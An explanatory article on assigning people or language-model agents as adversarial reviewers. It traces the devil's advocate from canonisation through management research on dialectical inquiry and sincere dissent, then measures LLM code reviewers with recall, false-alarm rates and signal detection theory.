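# Devil's advocates and adversarial reviewers: assigning an agent to find flaws

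## What an adversarial reviewer is

An adversarial reviewer is a person or language-model agent told to find flaws in a piece of work instead of judging it evenly. Committees and companies have long appointed devil's advocates so that they hear objections to a plan before acting on it. Software teams now give this role to language models, which review code, tests, plans and research drafts, many of them written by other language models.

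Suppose a programmer writes a function for a website's sign-up page that takes an email address, a password and a name from the web request, writes them to the database and returns the new user's identifier. A reviewer told to "review this" might say that the function does its job and approve it, perhaps with a remark about the password. The same reviewer told to "assume this is broken and find out how" might return a page of complaints. BMad's *Adversarial review*, guidance from a project that publishes workflows for building software with language models, lists eight objections to a similar function. It labels four of them "high": the function does not validate its input, it stores the password as plain text, anyone can call it without logging in, and it does not check whether the email address already has an account. The other four include a complaint that the function reports success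 even when it fails and a suggestion that it might return more than the identifier.

The plain-text password is a serious defect, since a thief who copies the database can read every password in it. Two other items on the list are spurious objections, meaning reported problems that do not exist or that break no requirement. People signing up have no account yet, so a public sign-up function has to accept callers who have not logged in, and BMad's own corrected version adds no login check. If the database call fails in the usual way, by raising an error, the line that reports success never runs.

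### Where the role comes from

The term "devil's advocate" comes from the Catholic Church's procedure for declaring saints. An official called the Promoter of the Faith had to write down every possible argument against a candidate, even slight ones, whatever he privately thought of the candidate. *Advocatus Diaboli* (Burtsell, 1907) dates the office to 1587, under Pope Sixtus V. Because his job was to oppose the evidence for holiness, people called him the devil's advocate, "half jocosely" in the words of *Promotor Fidei* (Fanning, 1911). According to Molinari's *Devil's Advocate*, the Church abandoned several promising cases because nobody could answer his objections. John Paul II removed the adversarial part of the role in 1983.

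Management researchers became interested in the devil's advocate as a remedy for groupthink. In *Groupthink*, the psychologist Irving Janis used that word for what happens when members of a close-knit group want agreement so much that they stop appraising the alternatives realistically. One of his main cases was the Bay of Pigs, the failed invasion of Cuba that President Kennedy and his advisers approved in 1961. Arthur Schlesinger, one of those advisers, had objected strongly to the plan in a memorandum but raised only a few timid questions in the meetings. Robert Kennedy took him aside at a birthday party and told him not to push further. Among other remedies, Janis proposed that a group appoint a devil's advocate at each meeting, so that dissent would be part of someone's job and no longer look like disloyalty. The theory of groupthink itself became widely accepted without evidence, according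 to an EBSCO overview.

### How agents pass work to each other

A language model takes in text and produces text that continues it. Its context is all the text it has available at a given moment, including the prompt, which contains its instructions. An agent is a language model with tools that let it open files, run commands and read the results. A role is a passage in the prompt, such as "you are a skeptical reviewer". The same model can therefore write code in one session and look for its flaws in the next.

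In the simplest loop, one agent is the author and another is the reviewer. The author receives a task and changes some files. The software that runs the team then passes the reviewer the requirements and the diff (the lines that the author added and removed). The reviewer returns a list of problems, and the author edits the code. This repeats until the reviewer finds no more problems or the loop reaches a limit. *Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026) adds a critic that examines the review. The reviewer and critic exchange text for at most five rounds, and the author edits the code only after they have settled on a consistent review. If the two agree straight away that the code has no flaws, the loop ends.

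Most designs give the reviewer a fresh context, meaning a session that has not seen the author's reasoning or the earlier conversation. Anthropic's *Best practices*, a guide to the coding agent Claude Code, recommends that the reviewer see only the diff and the criteria, so that it judges the result on its own terms. Instructors at UT Austin teach a similar rule because an agent that checks its own work starts from its own diagnosis of the problem, and its helpful tone tends to drift toward approval. They also recommend using a different model for the review, because a model has the same blind spots when it rereads its own work. But they teach that a fresh context helps only if the reviewer's role and evidence are bounded, and they ask whoever delegates the work to specify the objective, the expected output, the tools and the limits.

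### Recall, false-alarm rate and precision

A reviewer can fail by missing a defect or by objecting to sound work, and a test has to count both. Ulesov, Smirnov and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Catch a Rigged Backtest?*, did so with backtests, which are trials of a trading strategy on past market data. A backtest misleads if, for example, the strategy trades on prices that nobody could have known yet. The researchers built 48 backtests with a planted flaw and gave each a sound twin that differed in one detail of method. They then asked a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to audit all 96 without telling it which kinds of flaw to look for. On the version of the test that used program code, it produced these counts:

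| | Model flags it | Model passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed backtests | 35 | 13 | 48 |
| Sound backtests | 45 | 3 | 48 |
| Total | 80 | 16 | 96 |

*Recall* is the share of real defects that the reviewer reports, here 35 of 48, or 73 percent. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound work that the reviewer flags as defective, here 45 of 48, or 94 percent. *Precision* is the share of reported problems that are real, here 35 of 80, or 44 percent. The auditor flagged more sound backtests than flawed ones, a failure that recall does not measure. In one case it cited the lines that guard against data leakage as proof of leakage.

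Precision also depends on the share of submissions that are flawed, which was half in the experiment. If only 10 of 100 submissions were flawed and the model kept the same recall and false-alarm rate, it would flag about 7 flawed submissions and 84 sound ones, and its precision would fall to 8 percent.

Tests of code review often count individual comments, since one change can contain several bugs and a reviewer can make many comments. *CR-Bench* (2026) defines recall as the number of known bugs the comments identify divided by the total number of known bugs, and precision as that same number of identified bugs divided by the total number of comments. It adds a "usefulness rate" that also credits valid suggestions, because a comment can help a programmer without pointing to a known bug. Nobody can calculate a false-alarm rate from a test in which every change contains a bug, because the reviewer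 never sees sound work.

### Four meanings of "adversarial"

The word covers several arrangements that can behave quite differently.

Adversarial framing is wording that tells a reviewer to attack the work or to assume that it is flawed. UW-Madison DSI's *Guide*, a handout for a university course, has students tell the model to be skeptical and to "favor false positives over false negatives". In *Introducing Codex Plugin for Claude Code*, OpenAI offers a "more skeptical adversarial review" as a separate option from the standard review. A reviewer given such an instruction may still look hard and report no flaws.

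A duty to report problems removes or limits a reviewer's freedom to find nothing wrong. BMad Method's *Adversarial Review* forbids the reviewer to answer "looks good". If the reviewer finds nothing, it must halt and either analyse the work again or explain why. A copy of the project's review instructions on the software registry Tessl accepts an empty result from most kinds of review but treats it as suspicious in an adversarial one. A stricter form of this duty is an issue quota, which requires the reviewer to report a minimum number of problems. BMad Method warns that a reviewer required to find problems will do so "even when they don't exist", and leaves a human to sort them. Yet the longer BMad guidance counts three to eight real issues per review as a good sign and a steady zero or one as a lack of thoroughness. By that measure, a reviewer could be judged careless for correctly finding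 few problems in good work.

A devil's advocate argues against a plan without offering an alternative. In dialectical inquiry, someone builds a competing plan on opposed assumptions, the two sides debate, and the group reconciles the plans. A devil's advocate would list the faults of the sign-up function, while someone preparing a dialectical inquiry might question the assumption that the website should hold passwords at all and draft a version in which people log in through an outside identity service.

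An attack that can be executed produces a result rather than an opinion. To test the complaint about duplicate accounts, a tester can submit the same email address twice and count the accounts. Such tests matter most when the reviewers all agree. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), which used language models to hunt for security flaws, describes a case in which more than 80 agents, some of them dedicated adversarial reviewers, unanimously endorsed a serious flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The supposed flaw would have let an attacker decrypt messages by watching how the software reacted to malformed ones. The flaw did not exist, and a single empirical test exposed the error. This is one case, chosen by the paper as its most instructive failure, so it doesn't show how often such errors occur. It does show that assigning reviewers to attack a claim can fail, even with dozens of agents,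 where one mechanical check (a test, a compiler run or a proof checker) succeeds.

One prompt can combine several of these. For example, BMad Method includes both the stance and the duty, but its core rule doesn't require the reviewer to run anything.

### Even-handed reviewers and debates

An even-handed reviewer checks the work against its requirements, reports any flaws, and approves the work if it finds none. Despite its title, Qiu and Gill's protocol also lets the reviewer approve the code, and the critic targets the review.

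Even-handed instructions do not guarantee an accurate review. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) compared ordinary AI reviews of instruction files for coding agents with the problems that human reviewers had raised. Even the products that wrote substantial reviews caught fewer than 4 percent of those problems, and 141 of 446 reviews by OpenAI's Codex were single-sentence dismissals. In one hand-checked case, an AI reviewer praised a file's folder structure for avoiding a "legacy" directory; the human reviewer had objected that this directory did not exist. Models also report flaws that are not there. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) tested five models with three styles of prompt and found that the models frequently judged correct code to violate its requirements. More elaborate prompts could make this worse. An adversarial framing is therefore added to a baseline that already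 includes both missed problems and false alarms.

A debate differs from both kinds of review because somebody has to defend the work. In multi-agent debate, as Qiu and Gill describe it, several instances of a model exchange arguments before a judge or the group selects an answer. A review instead produces a list of problems that the author still has to sort. The old canonisation procedure was closer to a debate than to a modern adversarial review, because the patrons of the cause and a "saint's advocate" had to answer the Promoter of the Faith before the Church decided. When software teams send an attacking reviewer's list straight to the author, nobody hasEdefended the work or ruled on the objections.

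### More defects or more objections

Anthropic cautions that asking a reviewer for gaps tends to produce a list of them even for good work, and that an author who tries to fix every one ends up with needless layers of code and tests for cases that cannot happen. A longer list of objections is therefore no evidence that the role works. An adversarial framing might make the reviewer better at telling defective work from sound work (its sensitivity), or it might only lower the level of suspicion the reviewer needs before objecting (its threshold).

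Ulesov and colleagues ran a small version of the comparison. They gave DeepSeek a list of possible flaws, warned it that sound backtests were common, and changed only the role in the prompt. As an "auditor", the model caught all 48 flawed backtests and flagged none of the sound ones. As a "skeptical reviewer", it also caught all 48 but flagged 5 sound ones. As a "risk manager", it missed 2 flawed backtests and flagged 6 sound ones. The suspicious roles could hardly have done better than the auditor, which made no errors. The backtests were also synthetic, the model audited each one only once per role, and the 95 percent confidence intervals for 0 and 5 false alarms out of 48 overlap. To show whether an adversarial role helps, a test would need flaws that an ordinary reviewer misses, mixed with sound work that a suspicious reviewer might wrongly flag.

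## Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry in human groups

Management researchers have tested devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry on people since 1969. Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, counts 52 studies since then. In a typical experiment, students or managers work on a business problem. Some face organised opposition to a plan, while others receive a single expert plan or talk until they agree. Judges usually rate the decisions of groups that argue above those of groups that seek agreement, but members of the arguing groups like the process less. Other experiments compare assigned critics with people who sincerely disagree, and the sincere dissenters usually help more.

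### Mason's dialectical inquiry

Dialectical inquiry became a planning method when Richard Mason tried it in a company whose top executives had split into two camps. Simko (1992), in *An Empirical Investigation of Dialectical Inquiry in Group Problem-Solving Technologies*, describes the case in a history of the early research. The camps held almost opposite views about how to manage the company, and each view depended on assumptions that nobody had time to test before the deadline. Mason presented both sides to the executives himself and showed that ordinary figures, such as profit and return on investment, could each support either side. The executives disagreed about the assumptions they used to interpret the data, although they had thought they were arguing about the data itself. After watching the debate, they wrote a new plan.

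The procedure has five steps:

1. The group gathers one body of information, which both sides will use.
2. One side writes a plan and lists the assumptions behind it.
3. The other side writes a counterplan that rests on opposed assumptions.
4. The two plans meet in a structured debate. Nobody introduces new evidence at this stage, so the argument stays on the assumptions.
5. The group writes a final plan in the light of the contradictions that the debate exposed.

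Mason took the idea from the philosopher C. West Churchman, who had adapted it from Hegel. In this version, the conflict between a thesis and its opposite, the antithesis, leads to a synthesis that goes beyond both.

Dialectical inquiry suits problems that people can easily misdiagnose. Simko gives the example of a company that keeps losing market share. Its managers might plan a large reorganisation to cut costs when the real trouble is an unhappy and unmotivated sales force. Someone who had to build a counterplan might start from the sales force and so expose the mistake. A critic who accepted that costs were the problem might only argue about the size of the cuts.

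In 1978 Emshoff and Mitroff worked out a more mechanical way to produce the counterplan. Planners first write down the assumptions behind the existing strategy. They then negate each assumption and reread the data to see whether it could support a different strategy. Next they pool the old and new strategies and examine all the assumptions together, rating each by how important it is and how certain they are of it, and keep the acceptable ones. Finally they choose the best strategy. Mitroff and Emshoff wanted each side to see why the other read the situation differently, rather than to win the debate.

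Mason, Mitroff and their colleagues worked with managers in real organisations. In one company, which they disguised as "Majestic Metals", groups of managers debated internally and then with the other groups before settling on a plan. The researchers concluded that the managers had come to understand their assumptions better. But Simko notes that the field studies made no statistical comparison with other methods. They therefore don't show how well the same managers would have done after an ordinary meeting.

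### Cosier's objection to the rival plan

Devil's advocacy takes fewer steps than dialectical inquiry. A planner writes a plan, a critic attacks its assumptions and reasoning, and the planning team decides what to change.

In *Dialectical Inquiry in Strategic Planning* (1981), Cosier suggested that planners might get the benefit of examining their assumptions without specifying a counterplan, or alternative course of action. He argued that field studies supported dialectical inquiry, but not conclusively, and that other findings suggested a devil's advocate might be better.

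Cosier and his colleagues had tested this by giving people written advice, which was either an expert's plan alone, the plan and a counterplan, or the plan and a critique of it. Simko summarises several of these experiments, including the three below.

| Experiment | Participants and task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cosier and colleagues, 1978 | 108 business undergraduates managed a simulated shop for eight rounds, setting prices, product mix, advertising and promotions | Students with the critique earned more profit than those with the counterplan or the expert plan in all three simulated markets. They beat students without any advice in two of the three. |
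| Cosier and Aplin, 1980 | Planners at the charity United Way of America received a case and a committee report by post, then wrote a plan | Judges gave the most consistently low ratings to the plans of people who had received a counterplan. |
| Schwenk, 1982 | Business undergraduates predicted a company's price/earnings ratio from three financial indicators | Students with the critique, or with both a critique and a counterplan, did better than students with a counterplan or an expert plan alone. |

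Cosier and Schwenk offered an explanation after an earlier version of the prediction experiment, with 96 undergraduates. People given two contradictory plans may choose one and accept its assumptions, while people given a plan and a critique have no second plan to choose and may go back to the data to form new assumptions.

Schwenk's 1982 result fits this explanation, since the counterplan helped when it came with a critique. The result is not evidence that a counterplan does harm in itself, because the weak condition was a counterplan that nobody had used to criticise the first plan.

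However, these experiments did not really test Mason's method. The participants read documents instead of taking part in a structured debate, and the United Way planners each worked alone. Mitroff replied in 1982 that dialectical inquiry was above all a way of learning, by discovering new alternatives through intense argument. Predicting a price/earnings ratio gives people little chance to do that. The accuracy of a prediction is also much easier to measure than the value of a new idea, so the two camps were partly arguing about different things.

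Results from the prediction tasks were also inconsistent. In a 1980 experiment with three levels of goal difficulty and three decision contexts, Cosier found no significant difference overall between the two methods, but the order in which people met the contexts affected their performance. Schweiger and Finger (1984), in *The comparative effectiveness of dialectical inquiry and Devil's advocacy*, also found signs that presentation order mattered, and called the earlier findings equivocal.

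### Groups that argue and groups that seek agreement

In 1986 Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan compared groups of business students that used dialectical inquiry, devil's advocacy or a consensus approach, in which members discuss a problem until they can all accept an answer. The students analysed a written case about a company and recommended what it should do. Judges who taught or researched management then rated the groups' recommendations and the assumptions behind them.

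According to Simko, the dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy groups both produced better recommendations and assumptions than the consensus groups. The dialectical inquiry groups were better than the devil's advocacy groups at bringing assumptions to the surface. Members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted their group's decision more readily and were more eager to keep working together.

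Because business students might argue differently from people who plan for a living, *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) compared the same three methods among fast-advancing middle managers involved in strategic planning, who used the methods repeatedly. The dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy groups again made significantly better decisions than the consensus groups. Their members also reported reconsidering their own assumptions and recommendations more but, as before, accepted the group's decision less. This time the researchers found no differences between dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy, whereas dialectical inquiry had previously been better at bringing out assumptions.

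Practice helped. As the managers gained experience with the three methods, they made better decisions, needed less time and reacted more favourably.

A group can beat its average member just by listening to its best one. Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, compared each group's work with that of its individual members. Groups that used devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry produced significantly better recommendations and assumptions than their average member, but consensus groups did not. Simko adds that the arguing groups also beat their best individual member, while the consensus groups again showed no significant difference. The arguing groups must therefore have done more than adopt their strongest analyst's answer.

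Some of the benefit of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry over consensus could come from their added structure. Both methods give people a procedure with separate roles and stages, as well as permission to disagree. The student and manager experiments had consistent results, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but overlapping research teams ran them using similar methods.

The loss of acceptance could matter after the meeting, because a company needs people to carry out the plan. Simko tried to reduce the conflict with a variant of dialectical inquiry called dialectical exchange. He tested it on undergraduates, graduate students and managers, who ran simulated companies and competed in a computer game. Groups that used either method outperformed consensus groups. The two methods performed about equally well, but groups that used dialectical exchange perceived much less conflict.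 This suggests that a team may be able to keep the benefit of opposition with less bad feeling.

### Which method gives better decisions

By the end of the 1980s, reviewers had reached different conclusions from the same studies. Schwenk (1989) tried to settle the dispute in *A meta-analysis on the comparative effectiveness of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry* by combining the numerical results of separate studies. His conclusions differed from those of an earlier review that had not used this method.

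In 1990, Schwenk published another meta-analysis, this time of experiments comparing devil's advocacy, dialectical inquiry and plain expert advice. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) report that it found people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who were not. Also in 1990, Cosier and Schwenk advised managers to consider either devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry for important decisions, especially in large firms that operate in uncertain conditions.

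Later experiments did little to ease the choice between the methods. Valacich and Schwenk (1995), in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, wrote that earlier research had shown both to be better than an expert-based approach. In their laboratory experiment, groups solved a case problem either face to face or through computers. Groups with a devil's advocate considered more alternatives and chose a better recommendation than groups that used dialectical inquiry or an expert plan. This result supports Cosier's side more strongly than the early reading experiments did, because the groups had to discuss the problem and agree on an answer.

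Groups that communicated through computers considered more alternatives and were more satisfied with the process, but needed more rounds of voting to agree. The advantage over consensus may also shrink online. *Virtual Group Strategic Decision Making Using Structured Conflict and Consensus Approaches* (Fjermestad, 2005) compared dialectical inquiry with a consensus method in groups whose members worked in different places. It found no difference in decision effectiveness, although members of the dialectical groups perceived more depth in their discussions.

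How well these methods work also seems to depend on who is in the group. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro (1994) gave 25 groups a complicated planning task. They grouped people by cognitive complexity, roughly the number of different dimensions a person uses when thinking about a problem. Groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions than dialectical groups but took longer to make a plan. Among people of low cognitive complexity, groups with a devil's advocate wrote worse recommendations than the other groups, and their members took part less equally. A group may therefore need some skill to make use of a critic, though each of the four conditions had only about six groups, so the exact pattern may not be dependable.

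In business games, by contrast, groups that used methods based on dialectical inquiry performed better in simulated companies than groups with a devil's advocate, according to Simko's account of work by Chanin and Shapiro. Players in a game make decisions over several periods and see the results, which a single written case does not allow. A rival plan may be more useful when a group has time to develop it and can see whether its assumptions hold. Nobody has tested that explanation separately, though, and Chanin and Shapiro favoured a version of the dialectical approach.

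In his review of the 52 studies, Fjermestad concludes that the case and field studies support dialectical inquiry and the experiments favour devil's advocacy. He adds that it matters whether people take part in the argument or only receive its results. The field studies also involved managers and leaders, who were mostly absent from the experiments. The experiments deserve more weight on which method produces a better answer to a set problem, because they include comparison groups. They are less informative about whether a rival plan helps people notice that they are solving the wrong problem, which was Mason's reason for using one.

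### Whether the dissenter means it

In all these experiments, someone organised the opposition. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, asked whether an objection from someone assigned to object has the same effect as the same objection, in the same words, from someone who believes it.

Nemeth describes her first experiment on this in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). Four people sat at a table, separated by partitions, and communicated only by computer. They had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering in a personal injury case, choosing from eight bands in $75,000 steps, from "$1 to $75,000" to "over $525,000". Everyone initially favoured a low award, below $150,000.

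Each participant saw what looked like the other three's arguments, but the researchers had written them in advance. On the first ballot, the participant learned that two of the others agreed with her. In some groups the third agreed as well. In others he argued for a high award because he believed in it. In the rest he made the same arguments, but because the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate.

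Afterwards the participants wrote down their thoughts about the case. The researchers counted the thoughts and noted whether each was the participant's own or a paraphrase of something she had read, and whether it supported her original position. People who faced a sincere dissenter produced the most thoughts of their own and considered both sides evenly. People who faced a devil's advocate produced more thoughts supporting their original position than those who faced a sincere dissenter. Psychologists call this bolstering, where a person responds to an objection by looking for reasons she was right.

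The first experiment was limited because participants did not know what the devil's advocate believed. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate. The group did not know the first advocate's real opinion. It knew that the second privately agreed with the majority, and that the third believed what she was arguing, although the experimenter had also asked her to argue it.

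Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds. An accomplice of the researchers played the dissenter and typed the same prepared comments every time. The participants then listed as many solutions as they could, and the researchers scored the solutions for number and quality. Participants who heard the sincere dissenter did better than those who heard any of the three versions of the devil's advocate. The researchers found no significant difference between those three versions on any measure.

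The third version is the most surprising. The advocate believed her argument, everyone knew she believed it, and she used the same words as the sincere dissenter. The only difference was that someone had asked her to make the argument. If the listeners had cared only about her real opinion, this version should have worked as well as sincere dissent.

Nemeth's explanation is that people treat an argument differently when they know it is a performance. "When you're roleplaying, you can't argue with the person who's pretending," she tells Schlitz in an interview in *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*. Listeners cannot change the mind of someone who is playing a part. They also see none of the courage it takes to disagree with everyone else, so they have less reason to suspect that they are wrong. This is plausible, but it is her interpretation of the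 results. The experiments varied whether the dissent was sincere, and did not separately vary courage or the chance to persuade the dissenter.

Schweiger and his colleagues compared devil's advocacy with consensus, while Nemeth mainly compared it with sincere dissent, so their findings conflict less than they seem to. An assigned critic could be worse than a sincere one and still be better than none. Nemeth's bolstering result also comes from comparing a devil's advocate with a sincere dissenter, so it doesn't show that an assigned critic leaves people more entrenched than no critic would.

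Nemeth gave the sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate identical scripts, so neither could win by having better arguments. This isolated the effect of sincerity, but it also meant that neither critic could search for flaws. Committees often appoint a devil's advocate to find objections that nobody has thought of. The experiments measured how people respond to a critic, and did not test whether an assigned critic finds more or fewer flaws than a sincere one.

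Nemeth thinks organisations can imitate sincere dissent to some extent. She describes an investment firm, Finchwood Capital, where people who have already decided to buy a stock spend several days writing a memo about why the decision is wrong, and must then defend the memo against questions. She calls this about as close as one can get without an actual dissenter. The writers have to look hard at their own decision instead of listening to someone else play devil's advocate, which could avoid the bolstering problem. She does not compare these decisions with similar ones made without a memo.

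Nemeth also cites the Catholic Church. After it abolished the adversarial role in 1983, it invited the writer Christopher Hitchens to speak against Mother Teresa's cause for sainthood. Hitchens had publicly called her a fraud, so he was arguing a view he already held. The Church heard his argument and decided it was irrelevant. Nemeth suspects that he still improved the scrutiny of the evidence, but this is a guess, because there is no inquiry without him to compare it with.

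### Groups whose members already disagree

A manager who wants sincere dissent can choose people who already disagree. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey tested this in *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), focusing on how groups look for information. A group that favours one option tends to seek more evidence for it than against it, and so becomes surer of a choice it has hardly tested.

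The researchers recruited 201 employees and managers from businesses and public organisations and put them in groups of three. They first asked each person which alternative they preferred. In some groups all three members preferred the same alternative, and in others one member disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind used a devil's advocate. This design separates the effect of real disagreement from the effect of assigning a devil's advocate.

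Groups with real disagreement avoided one-sided information searches more effectively than groups with a devil's advocate. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey identified confidence as an important factor. A group whose members disagree is presumably less certain of its first choice, so it has more reason to read evidence against it. A group that knows its critic is only playing a part may stay as confident as before. This fits Nemeth's account, although the researchers measured what kind of information people sought instead of counting their thoughts.

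The two kinds of dissent may also work together. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2009) studied groups that put more money into a losing course of action, as managers might with a failing product because they have already spent so much on it. Participants first said individually how they would divide money between two alternatives. The researchers then formed groups of three whose members either agreed or disagreed, and asked one member of some groups to act as devil's advocate. Over several decisions, the tendency to escalate fell in groups that had both real disagreement and a devil's advocate.

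The role may have given a person who already had doubts a reason to keep voicing them. Members who all agreed would have had less to draw on. If so, the role would be useful for protecting an existing minority, which is close to what Irving Janis wanted from it. This is hard to reconcile with Nemeth's experiment, where asking a sincere believer to play devil's advocate removed the benefit. That might be because Nemeth's dissenter followed a script, while members of these groups could argue freely. The result also shows only that people escalated less. Putting more money into a losing project is sometimes the right choice, and the researchers treat whether the groups behaved rationally as a question for discussion.

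Experiments with *hidden profiles* measure success more clearly. In a hidden profile, the members hold different pieces of the relevant information, and they can identify the best option only by combining them. For example, three people might have to choose between two job applicants. All three know the same two strengths of the first applicant, but each knows a different strength of the second. Each person prefers the first applicant because they know of two strengths in the first and only one in the second, although together they know of three in the second. If they discuss only what they all know, they choose the wrong person.

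In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations* (2006), Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues studied 135 groups of three, varying what members preferred before discussion. Groups with dissent found the correct solution more often. They did better still if one member already favoured the correct solution, but dissent could help even when nobody did. It made no difference whether one person disagreed with the other two or all three disagreed with each other. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues attributed the benefit mainly to discussion being more intense, and partly to its being less biased. This supports Nemeth's claim that a dissenter can be useful even when wrong, because dissent leads others to say things they would otherwise have kept to themselves.

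An assigned critic can help with the same kind of problem. *Uncovering hidden profiles* (Waddell, Roberto and Yoon, 2013) found that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that discussed freely. They also had more affective conflict, meaning personal friction and anger rather than disagreement about the task. The researchers warn that this could make the chosen solution harder to carry out, and recommend the technique only for teams that are used to constructive criticism. They add that similar experiments suggest a smaller benefit when the information is more strongly hidden. Because the study compared devil's advocacy with free discussion, its result is compatible with the finding that real disagreement works better than an assigned role.

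### What the experiments measured

Most of these studies score the decision that follows the argument. Schweiger's judges rated recommendations and assumptions, Cosier measured profits in a simulated shop, and Nemeth counted thoughts and solutions. Few researchers counted how many real flaws the critic found or how many of the critic's objections were spurious, so the studies don't give the recall or false-alarm rate of a human devil's advocate.

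The quality of a group's final decision does not show how many of the critic's objections were correct. A critic might make ten objections to a plan, of which only two are correct. If the planners recognise those two and ignore the rest, the plan improves, and a judge who reads only the final version gives it a higher mark without seeing the time spent on the other eight. If the planners cannot tell which objections are correct, they might weaken a good plan to satisfy the critic, so the same critic could look useful in one group and harmful in another. Stone's low-complexity groups may have made poor recommendations for this reason, but the experiment did not track individual objections.

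In the United Way experiment, the judges complained that planners who had received a counterplan took too few risks, which is a slight hint of excessive caution. As Simko points out, those planners had nobody to argue with. Someone who reads two opposed plans and cannot question either author might well choose the safest compromise, so the complaint may not apply to groups that hold a real debate.

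A case about a company's strategy rarely has one right answer, so expert judgement is a reasonable way to score answers. By contrast, a reviewer of a calculation or a computer program can often check whether a particular objection is correct. The hidden-profile experiments are more like these tasks because they have a best answer, but researchers score the group's final choice, not the critic's individual objections.

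Most of the experimental groups were also temporary, and Simko observes that their members did not have to work together the next morning. Schweiger's managers became more comfortable with the methods over repeated sessions, but a few sessions cannot show what happens to a team that hears a devil's advocate at every meeting for years. Its members might learn to use the objections better or to ignore them. That would depend on how people react to a colleague in a familiar role, and researchers cannot assume that language models react the same way without testing them.

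## Better detection or a lower threshold for objecting

An instruction that makes a reviewer catch more defects may have changed the reviewer's sensitivity, its threshold for objecting, or both. Signal detection theory, a method from the study of human perception, measures the two separately.

### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory assumes that each piece of work gives the reviewer some amount of evidence that something is wrong. Defective work usually gives more evidence than sound work, but a correct program can look odd and a subtle bug can look harmless. The reviewer's sensitivity, d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the average evidence from defective work and from sound work, in standard deviations. The reviewer objects when the evidence exceeds a threshold, c, measured from the midpoint between those two averages.

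Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the usual formulas. For a reviewer they become:

d′ = z(recall) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(recall) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z turns a percentage into a position on the bell-shaped normal curve, so 50 percent becomes 0, 84 percent becomes about 1 and 16 percent becomes about −1. A reviewer with a d′ of 0 cannot tell defective work from sound work. A reviewer with a positive c is slow to object, and one with a negative c is quick to object.

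Suppose a reviewer catches 84 percent of defects and flags 16 percent of sound work. Its d′ is 2 and its c is 0. Someone rewrites its instructions, and it now catches 98 percent of defects. If it also flags 50 percent of sound work, its d′ is still 2 and its c has fallen to −1. It objects on weaker evidence but is no better at telling defective work from sound work.

Higher recall alone therefore doesn't prove that a reviewer is better at detecting flaws. A reviewer that rejects everything has perfect recall and a false-alarm rate of 100 percent. The formulas don't work at these rates because z(100 percent) is infinite, so researchers usually add 0.5 to the numbers of hits and false alarms and 1 to the total numbers of defective and sound items. If the test has as many sound items as defective ones, this correction gives the reviewer a d′ of 0.

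Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, can hide the same problem. Dong and colleagues describe a test of whether models call an outside tool at the right times. Two small models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, had almost the same accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64. Gemma rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while Phi called it most of the time, often unnecessarily. Telling the models to call the tool more readily might help Gemma but would probably harm Phi.

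*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured an almost pure change of threshold in models that audit other models' work. Five models checked restaurant recommendations, each of which either met all the customer's requirements or broke exactly one. The researchers kept the recommendation and the evidence the same and varied only an attached account of how carefully the recommender had checked its answer. When the evidence had no labels to show which restaurant it described, the auditors rejected 39 percent of correct recommendations that came without an account and 60 percent of those that came with a detailed one. Their sensitivity (d′) changed little, from 2.4 to 2.7, but their threshold for objecting (c) fell from −0.94 to −1.59. They already caught about 99 percent of the errors, so nearly all the additional rejections were of correct recommendations.

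A lower threshold can still be worthwhile if a missed defect is far more harmful than a false alarm. Chen and colleagues calculated that, with equal numbers of correct and flawed recommendations, the detailed account would be worthwhile only if a missed error were about fifteen times as harmful as a false alarm.

The two formulas assume that the evidence varies equally for sound and defective work, and *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) describes a more general measure for when it does not. Dong and colleagues also warn that c depends on the mix of examples in a test. Researchers can compare two reviewers' thresholds on the same test, but the difference between a c of −0.5 on one test and 0.5 on another may partly reflect the examples.

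### Twelve reviewers of hardware code

*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tests how well models review Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. It has 114 pairs of modules, small units of a circuit design. The two modules in each pair have the same specification, but only one passes a simulation test. Of the buggy modules, 97 are real failures by code-writing models, and people planted the bugs in the other 17. The reviewer sees one module at a time, cannot run it, and must answer "correct" or "buggy" or abstain.

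In November 2026 Mahmud ran the test on 12 models, counting Claude Haiku 5.5 twice because it ran with and without extended thinking. Together they wrongly rejected correct modules 325 times and missed bugs 59 times, with Llama 3.3 70B responsible for 30 of the misses. Eleven of the 12 missed at most 3.5 percent of the bugs, while false-alarm rates ranged from 1.8 to 58.8 percent.

The recall and false-alarm rates below are Mahmud's. The other columns apply the formulas to the counts behind them.

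| Reviewer | Recall | False-alarm rate | d′ | c | Precision if 1 module in 10 is defective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 96.5% | 1.8% | 3.92 | 0.15 | 86% |
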